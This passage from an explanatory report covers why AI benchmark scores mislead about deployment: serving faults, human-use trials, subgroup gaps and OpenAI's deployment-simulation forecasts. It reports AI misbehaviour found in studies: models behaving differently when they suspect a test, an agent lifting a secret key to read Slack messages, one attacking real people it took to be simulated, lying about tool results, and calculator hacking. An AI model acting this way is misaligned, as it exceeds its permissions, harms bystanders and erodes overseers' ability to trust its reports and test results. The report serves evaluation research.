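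The gap between 93.3% and 80.0% is four problems out of 30, and competition mathematics probably exaggerates the difference a customer-service desk would notice. The cause of the gap is more worrying than its size, because a customer could have read an accurate evaluation report, chosen the right model and setting, and still received something else without any error message.

Closed models have the same problem, even though only the developer or a few partners serve them. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described faults that had made some of Claude's answers worse that August and September. One fault sent requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how the company spread its traffic. Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations had not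 detected the decline users were reporting. The model's published scores had not changed, and they were still a fair guide for most requests but not for a minority.

### People

Most benchmarks give the model a complete, well-written question and grade its reply. In deployment, a person has to decide what to tell the model and what to do with its answer, and much can go wrong at both steps.

The clearest measurement comes from a medical study, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public written scenarios about someone falling ill. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control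 group, any source they liked. Doctors had decided the right answers beforehand.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The models named a relevant condition in 19 cases out of 20, but participants who used them did no better on either measure than the control group, who used a search engine or their own judgement.

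The transcripts suggest why. Participants often left out important symptoms, as they might with a doctor, and the models did not reliably ask about them. In other conversations, a model mentioned a relevant condition, sometimes among wrong ones, but the participant did not include it in the final answer. Scoring only the model's replies would miss this second kind of failure.

Bean and colleagues also found that neither scores on medical examination questions nor conversations in which another language model played the patient predicted the result. The second finding is awkward for developers, because simulated users are the obvious way to test thousands of conversations without paying thousands of people. A simulated patient tends to describe symptoms in an orderly way and follow the advice it gets.

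These figures may not hold for real patients or newer models. The participants were imagining an illness from a page of text, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse. The models are also several generations old as of late 2026. A newer one may ask better questions and close part of the gap, but confirming that would take another trial with people. A higher examination score would not be enough, since scores were already high in this study.

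Even trained professionals can gain much less from a model than its score when working alone would suggest. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave 50 physicians either GPT-4 plus their usual reference works or the reference works alone. The median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76% and 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points above the physicians who had only the reference works. A hospital that bought the model because of its solo score would have expected a much larger benefit than these physicians got.

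The retailer's customers may leave out details just as a user might leave out a symptom, for example by writing only "it came broken, I want my money back". The 500 test conversations came from contractors who knew that each one needed a correct resolution, and they may well have given the order number and date without being asked. Real customers will forget these details, lose patience, or misread an instruction to post the item back within 14 days. If the grader checks only as far as the agent's last message, it will count a conversation as a success even when the customer misreads the return instruction and never gets the refund.

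### Population and site

The cases a model handles in use can also differ from those in the test. Hospitals learned this with an older kind of AI, a tool that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, sold the tool and reported in its own documents an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it when Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

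A study in Michigan measured an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis prediction tool, lower than Epic had reported. The tool raised alerts in 18% of all stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, or 67%. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. Part of the gap between the study's results and Epic's may come from different definitions of sepsis and of when it begins, so the study does not prove that Epic's figures were wrong for the hospitals where Epic obtained them. But the Michigan staff who had to respond to the alerts needed figures for their own patients, and those did not exist until someone tested the tool there.

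A classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026 shows the same issue and is much better documented. It estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material, and platforms use such tools to find abusive images that nobody has identified before. OpenAI's accompanying model card (2026) has separate sections for offline tests, performance by demographic group, results in live use and trials by partner companies. Companies in this field had hardly ever published such figures.

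The most serious finding is that detection varied by race. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier's main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported racial groups. It missed about 39% of the abusive images in the first group and 10% to 16% in the others, so it was roughly two and a half to four times as likely to miss an abusive image tagged as Black. An overall detection rate would have hidden this difference, and a platform with many Black users would have had no warning that its own rate was likely to be lower.

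Rodriguez and colleagues also caution that the gap will carry over to real platforms only if the test images resemble those the platforms receive, and that US racial categories are a poor measure of what a child looks like in a photograph. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on restricted data from past cases, with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US non-profit, so a classifier built on the British police's image database might have quite different weaknesses.

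Publishing such a figure carries a commercial risk. Rodriguez and colleagues say that companies fear criticism and legal liability, and OpenAI's classifier now has a known racial gap while its competitors' classifiers have none on record. Choosing a competitor for that reason would be a mistake, because research on text moderation and image filtering has found similar disparities for years. A competitor's classifier may be better or worse, and buyers can't tell which without published results.

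In an offline test, testers can count the abusive images a classifier misses because experts have already labelled every image. On a live service, reviewers can directly check only the images it flags, because nobody has labelled the rest. For images that users uploaded, OpenAI estimated that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 to find the same 200. That would greatly reduce the work of reviewers, who have to look at every flagged image. But these figures only compare the new tool with the old one, and another company would need the actual share of correct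 flags to plan its staffing.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common abusive images are on a site, even if the classifier behaves identically everywhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier catches 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000. If one upload in 100 is abusive, a million uploads produce 9,000 correct flags and about 990 false ones, so about nine flags in ten are correct. If one upload in 10,000 is abusive, the same number of uploads produces 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so about one flag in twelve is correct. A team on the second site that relied on the first site's figure would wrongly accuse many people.

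OpenAI's partners reported results that measure different things. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, but this figure leaves out flags the classifier was less sure of. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one flagged case in four led to a ban, a rate that also depends on the company's rules for banning people. SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. That figure accounts for missed cases but not false alarms. Newsroom America gives all three results in a single sentence, and a hurried reader could easily conclude that the classifier works three times as well at fal as at invideo AI.

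### Who can measure which difference

Developers are in the best position to measure the effect of the harness, because they can rerun the same model on the same tasks and change one setting at a time. ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $359,000 in total, which no retailer would spend to choose a support agent. A developer can reasonably publish results for its own production settings and for a plain interface, and say how much memory each one allows. But it can't test software that a customer has yet to write, so the retailer has to do that. The retailer would learn more about that software by testing it on a hundred of its own conversations than from a more precise published score.

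A developer can help customers check how hosts run its model by publishing a standard set of requests and the results it gets on its own machines. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi models, did something like this in 2025, when it compared how reliably different hosts' versions of Kimi K2 called outside tools. But a host can change its software the next day, so a customer needs to repeat a small fixed test on the service it pays for. If the score falls while the model's name stays the same, the customer has specific evidence to show the host.

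Developers can afford to run trials with people, and there seems to be little reason to skip them when a model will give medical or legal advice to the public. Such a trial can show whether typical users leave out important facts or misread the answers, but it can't reproduce a particular hospital's staff, their training or the time they have for each patient. Developers can learn more from production traffic after release, but by then people are already relying on the answers.

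Results are harder to break down by population. A developer can report results by group only if it has enough labelled cases from each, and only the user knows which groups its service receives cases from, and how many. The user can normally supply the missing results by testing a sample of its own cases. The retailer, for example, can collect 200 past conversations in Portuguese, with the photographs, and have its staff judge the agent's replies before any customer sees one.

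A platform that wants to check the abuse classifier has no such option. Possessing the images is a crime in most countries, so the platform can't assemble a test set to measure how many the classifier misses, or whether it misses more of them when the child is Black. The platform can count false alarms by reviewing the images the classifier flags. To learn about missed images, it depends on tests run with the few organisations that may lawfully hold the material, and on developers who are willing to publish the results.

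## Testing under conditions close to deployment

A sample of 200 past conversations in Portuguese would represent the retailer's ordinary work, including easy requests. For most safety tests, developers instead collect cases that earlier models handled badly, because a sample of ordinary conversations would contain too few examples of a fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations. OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's factual errors on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as wrong, and its honesty in coding on tasks selected to elicit false reports. The company says that these error rates, like those from its Production Benchmarks, do not represent average traffic.

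### Hard cases and ordinary ones

Tests on hard prompts and tests on ordinary use can give very different figures for the same model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, reports both for GPT-5.4. On hard prompts about graphic violence, the model gave unsafe replies 16.9% of the time. In ordinary ChatGPT use, disallowed violent content appeared in 13.7 of every 100,000 replies, about 1,200 times less often.

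The problems also ranked differently on the hard prompts than in ordinary use. On the hard prompts, the unsafe rate for sexual content was 6.7%, less than half the rate for violence, but in ordinary use disallowed sexual content was eight times as common as violent content. GPT-5.4 never failed on the hard prompts about non-violent crime, but in ordinary use it gave improper help with such crimes in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies.

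Developers still need to test with hard prompts. A tester reading ordinary traffic would go through almost 9,000 replies before finding one failure of that last kind, and if the harm is severe, the developer has to know how the model responds even if the request is rare. But a buyer can't use results from hard prompts to estimate how often something will go wrong. That estimate requires a representative sample of real use, so the report should say whether the testers used hard prompts or a representative sample.

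### Evaluation awareness

A model may also recognise that it is in an artificial test, and researchers check for this in several ways. They can search the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, for remarks about being in a test. They can show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Some also look for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work, whether or not the model concludes that it is in a test.

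Measured rates of evaluation awareness have risen quickly. In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research put the rate at 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. When Apollo tested Astra, the model expressed awareness in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6% at the maximum. The percentages come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges and found that the model frequently considered whether its surroundings were simulated. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research also found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

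Models can become more aware that they are being tested even if developers don't train them on safety tests. OpenAI found that o3's explicit awareness in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of training that was aimed only at capability and included no alignment tasks.

Readers of a report need to know whether a model's awareness of being tested changed the result, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, a clean test result for Fable 5.2 would understate how often it cheats in deployment. Hobbhahn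 described a similar effect, in which covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. For example, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in real work.

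Models can also misjudge whether their environment is real. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the test and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it believes nothing is real. Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model suspects a test, so Apollo declined to draw conclusions from Astra's low rates.

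A report should state how often the model showed awareness of being tested and what difference that made, because readers can't correct for a bias without knowing its direction. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, faults the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on the second point. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and connected test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, the card gives little or no indication of which way awareness shifted those choices, or by how much.

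One partial remedy is to report failure rates separately for runs with and without signs that the model suspected a test, but this works only while those signs are visible. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A model that stopped writing down its suspicions would look less aware on every measure that relies on its written reasoning.

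### Deployment simulation, step by step

Testers can avoid most of these problems by starting from real conversations. OpenAI does this with a method called deployment simulation. Suppose people are using GPT-5.2 and the developer wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave once it replaces GPT-5.2.

1. The team samples user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2, after software has removed identifying details. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message and discards the rest.
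2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in surroundings as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The team adds anything important to its list of categories, freezes the grader's instructions for each one, and counts. If the grader finds hateful content in 25 of 100,000 simulated replies, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.
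5. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compares the observed rates with the forecasts.

The real openings give the model few signs that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it to distinguish tests from real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of conventional test transcripts as tests, often because of obvious cues such as an exam-style question, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. In many of the real conversations it mislabeled, people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

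If the retailer already has an older chatbot, it could do the same thing on a small scale. It could take 1,000 conversation openings from the chatbot's records, have the new agent write the next reply with the refund tool disconnected, and ask staff to grade the results. Williams and colleagues simulated a single reply each time because preliminary experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates of how often a reply contains misbehaviour. But the retailer also wants to know whether the customer ends up with the refund, which a single reply may not show because the outcome may depend on what happens five messages later.

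### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues score a forecast by dividing the larger of the predicted and observed rates by the smaller, so a perfect forecast scores 1. The measure treats overestimates and underestimates alike. If the observed rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 per 100,000 both score 1.5. It suits rare events, where a difference of a few cases per 100,000 can mean that a problem has doubled. A count of zero would make the ratio infinite or undefined, so the team calculates the rate for K cases in N replies as (K + ½)/(N + 1). Zero cases in 100,000 replies then counts as about 0.5 per 100,000.

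OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, covering both disallowed content, such as harassment, and conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. OpenAI reported a median error of 1.5.

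The team first tested whether the simulation could predict whether a problem would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's hard prompts on the nine content categories that both methods covered, across three changes of model. The observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%).

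Part of that gap comes from extremism, where the hard prompts produced no failures for any model. They therefore predicted no change in all three cases, and the team scored each as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. On the 14 smaller changes, the hard prompts did slightly better, with 9 correct against 8. The simulation is probably the better guide to large changes, but there were only 13 of them, and many involve the same categories of behaviour.

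The simulation did less well against a simpler forecast, which assumes that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did not improve on this forecast overall (p = 0.6567). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories. The table gives six of them, with rates per 100,000 replies.

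| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Stating facts the model's own reasoning doubts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
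| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tool results would triple. A developer with that forecast could have tried to fix the problem before release.

Williams and colleagues stress that the simulation did better where it matters most. It beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. This is a fair point about the method's potential, but nobody knows on release day which rates are about to change, so a developer who sees a predicted jump still has to decide whether it is real or a fault in the simulation.

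The simulation's largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model opens its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. It also got the direction of change wrong, implying a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 when the rate in fact tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

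The same behaviour provides the only evidence that the audit can find something new. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team later ran the audit on a simulation of that release and found that it would have caught the problem in advance. But this is one fairly common behaviour, and the test was run in hindsight. OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000, so the company still needs hard prompts and deliberate attacks to find rare, severe failures.

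The paper's title describes predictions made before release, but the GPT-5.4 forecasts behind these results only partly fit that description. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After looking, the team found two mistakes in the comparison figures. In one, someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate for doubtful facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look much worse. Correcting this moved the p-value from about 0.20 to 0.66. Williams and colleagues publish the results at every stage, so readers can see that the correction weakened the evidence for their own method.

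### Why some forecasts missed

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated surroundings differ from the real product, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with an extra run in which GPT-5.4 replied to openings from its own later conversations. The model and the kind of conversation both matched real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the surroundings. They compared this run with the original, which used openings from GPT-5.2's conversations in the same surroundings, to isolate the effect of the changed conversations.

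The surroundings accounted for most of the largest errors, including calculator hacking. If the team could have reproduced them perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5. The main suspected cause is the software that generated the simulated replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. The team says it has since dealt with this. That is encouraging, because an engineering fault is easier to fix than a change in what users ask. OpenAI can confirm that the fix worked only by comparing another set of forecasts with what happened. The two sources of error can also partly cancel out, so a forecast may be accurate even when both are present.

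Users' behaviour still matters. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues took their conversation openings from a long period and now think that the most recent conversations might have been better. Even recent conversations cannot show how people will use an ability that no earlier model had.

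The 1.3 million conversations also leave out much of OpenAI's business, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, and the API, which other companies use to build on the models. The study excludes employees' conversations, temporary chats, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Because of technical limits, it also excludes any conversation with a file attached. The retailer would connect through the API, and its customers attach photographs of broken goods, so the study contains no traffic like its own. The published rates are a reasonable guide for someone whose staff will type questions into ChatGPT.

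### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to simulate because their work changes the things they work on. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps in one task, including reading and editing files, running programs and sending requests to other services. To replay the task faithfully, testers would have to restore everything to its earlier state. Testing an unreleased model on live systems instead could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

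Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate tool responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. The simulator had access to the tool results from the original session, a copy of the code from that time, and a database of past tool responses. It also had read-only access to network services. To test the realism, they showed another model a real ending and a simulated one and asked which was real. A judge that was guessing would pick the simulated ending 50% of the time. This one picked it 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them.

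OpenAI repeated the exercise for Astra on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced the final stretch of every task, and a monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The monitor flagged Astra at that level 34 times (0.063% of tasks) and Sol 73 times (0.135%). In one of Astra's cases, a user wanted to know why notifications were arriving twice, and the model took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

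Less severe flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra, but Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often. A company whose agents work near sensitive accounts might care more about that increase than about the overall drop.

This simulation was less convincing than the earlier one. The judge picked Astra's simulated ending as the real one 42.6% of the time, and Astra showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI gives more weight to the 42.6% because several different models had produced the original sessions. Still, Astra may have behaved better partly because it showed this awareness more often. When OpenAI dropped every task in which either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Stated awareness is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but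 this check can't rule out awareness that Astra did not write down.

OpenAI presents these figures mainly as evidence about risk inside the company. Its engineers have their own code and permissions, so they don't represent a shop's customers well. The comparison between the two models is probably more reliable than either model's rate, since both used the same imperfect tools.

### Public conversations in place of private ones

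Only a developer has its users' private conversations, so an outsider who wants to run a deployment simulation needs a public substitute. OpenAI tested one called WildChat, which contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 that people agreed to share in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 of these conversations, had newer models write the final reply, and compared the misbehaviour rates with those in OpenAI's own traffic.

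The old conversations in WildChat were still useful for forecasting. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Individual forecasts can be much less accurate. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% fell within a factor of about 11 of the true rate, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could correspond to a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

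WildChat predicted far less accurately in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. They put the errors there at about 37 times those in the other categories. This seems inconsistent with their average error of 3.6 across all eight misconduct categories, which include these six, so the two figures must rest on different calculations. Errors for the six were also significantly larger on a separate statistical measure. They were larger because about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and few involve the long work with tools that agents now do. WildChat is therefore a poor predictor of failures such as the retailer's agent saying it has sent a refund when it has not.

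Outsiders also lack access to the models' private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge whether a false statement was deliberate. Without it, the average error in the misconduct categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because graders can hardly detect uncertainty that appears only in the private reasoning.

### What outsiders still cannot check

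Outsiders can compare the forecasts that OpenAI registered for GPT-5.4 with the rates it later published. But OpenAI chose the categories, wrote the graders' instructions, drew the sample and measured the outcome, and one of its own models did the grading. Because the records are private, readers have to trust the published rates unless someone independent checks them.

A forecast can match the rate measured after release even when both are wrong. The method uses the same graders before and after release, which makes the comparison fair but leaves their mistakes in both figures. If a grader misses half of all lies about tools in both the simulation and real use, the forecast will look accurate, but both rates will be half what they should be. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, but an outsider would need a sample of the graded conversations to repeat that check.

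It is also unclear how well WildChat predicts how often other companies' models misbehave with real users. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 of its prompts, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's automated test with invented scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical. Both methods may be measuring the same general quality in a model, and neither ranking shows how often a model from Anthropic or Google misbehaves with its own users. Those developers could run WildChat on their models and publish how much the results differ from the misbehavior rates in their own traffic, without releasing any conversations.

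## Turning test outcomes into failure rates

Even a realistic test produces a count, such as 83 successes in 100 tasks. That count gives users only a rough idea of how often the model will fail, because another 100 tasks of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different score.

### The interval around a score

ISED uses 83 out of 100 as its example and gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. The Wilson formula, a standard method, produces the same range. Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

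(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If testers repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a retailer with 10,000 conversations a week, this interval corresponds to between 1,100 and 2,600 failures a week. Testing four times as many tasks roughly halves the interval's width. For an agent that succeeds 92% of the time, testers need about 2,800 conversations to estimate the rate to within one percentage point either way.

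A report that compares two models should give an interval for the difference between their scores. ISED warns that if one model scores 83 and another 87, their intervals overlap and there may be no reason to think that either is better. That warning is sensible for separate tests, but it can be too cautious when both models attempt the same tasks, because a hard task pulls both scores down. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, tested a model on 98 simulated retail tasks before and after extra training. It scored 64.0% before and 67.9% after, each with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about four points, so the intervals overlapped almost entirely. But the difference was 3.9 points with a standard error of only 0.8, which chance is unlikely to explain.

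### Different tasks and repeated runs

An agent may resolve a conversation on one run and fail the same conversation on the next. So a score could have come out differently either because the testers picked other tasks or because the same tasks went another way. With M tasks and N runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average score as

(B + W/N) ÷ M

B is the variance in true success rates between tasks. W is the variance between runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. For a task with success rate p, that variance is p(1 − p). The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. Extra runs per task reduce only the W term, while extra tasks reduce both terms.

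Suppose the retailer has the budget for 500 runs of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on average. If every conversation has the same 90% chance of success, running 100 conversations five times each is as informative as running 500 once, and the standard error is 1.3 percentage points either way. If the agent always succeeds on 90% of conversations and always fails on the rest, repeats add no information, so the standard error is 3 points with 100 conversations but still 1.3 with 500. The retailer doesn't know in advance which case it faces, so it would do better to spend most of the budget on new conversations and repeat only a smaller sample.

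A common mistake is to count every run as a separate task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each, and the average score was 48%. Treating the 400 runs as 400 tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure was 7.3. This mistake would narrow the reported interval from about 34% to 63% down to about 43% to 53%.

The right interval also depends on the claim being reported. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the success rate on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. It is uncertain only because results vary between runs, so testers can measure it almost exactly with enough runs. Generalized accuracy is the success rate on all potential questions like those in the benchmark,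 and it stays uncertain however many times testers repeat the benchmark questions.

Keller and colleagues tried different ways of calculating benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy for 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, explains that the usual shortcut, dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Running each question more times can narrow the generalized interval somewhat. A generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, narrows it further but requires more assumptions about the data. Some pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in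 generalized accuracy. A developer could then truthfully say that its model did better on those questions, without having shown that it would do better on similar ones.

The same analysis can reveal different patterns of failure behind equal scores. The models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and one about spotting invalid logic. Results on the table questions were more consistent from run to run but varied more from question to question. That pattern is easier to plan around, because users can find the difficult questions and send them to a person.

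Generalized accuracy still covers only tasks that resemble the benchmark, so no statistical model can turn results in English into an estimate for Portuguese.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers summarise repeated runs of a task with two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a task with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Testers calculate both for each task, then average across tasks.

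The order of those steps matters. Three agents with the same 90% average can differ widely over eight runs:

| How the agent's successes are spread | Average | At least one success in eight | Success in all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 80% of the time | 90% | over 99.99% | 58% |
| Nine tasks in ten always succeed, one always fails | 90% | 90% | 90% |

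The 43% is 0.9⁸. In the second row, half the tasks contribute 100% and the other half 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the average is 58%. Anyone who has only the 90% average can't tell which row applies.

Testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs, and Milletarì and Kundu show that raising the observed success rate to the power k gives an estimate that is too high on average. Suppose the agent resolves a conversation in four runs out of five. Those five runs make ten possible pairs, and both runs succeed in six of them, so the estimate for two runs is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate gives 64%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 507 business tasks, also uses powers of the success rate, but it runs each task 20 times. At an 80% success rate, that reduces the discrepancy for two runs to less than a percentage point.

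The gap between the two measures can be large. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, the agent GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54.2% of one group of 48 tasks, but all three times on only 31.2%. The higher figure includes tasks the agent failed once or twice, so it reflects what the agent can do when retries are allowed.

Pass@k is useful when a person or program can easily pick out a good result, as with code that must pass a set of tests. It is also the relevant measure when an attacker can keep trying. The retailer can't handle a customer's refund request eight times and keep the best result. It needs the average success rate to predict how many conversations will fail, and pass^k to find out whether eight customers with the same problem would all get the right outcome. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises many papers for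 reporting only single-attempt success, often from one run, and rarely stating the number of runs.

A better average can also hide new failures. On 104 banking-support tasks, the extra training that Milletarì and Kundu studied raised the average success rate from 47.9% to 62.4%, but the observed rate fell on 28 of the tasks. Some of those drops are probably due to chance, but a bank that had built its procedures around the old model would still want a list of the 28 tasks.

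### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

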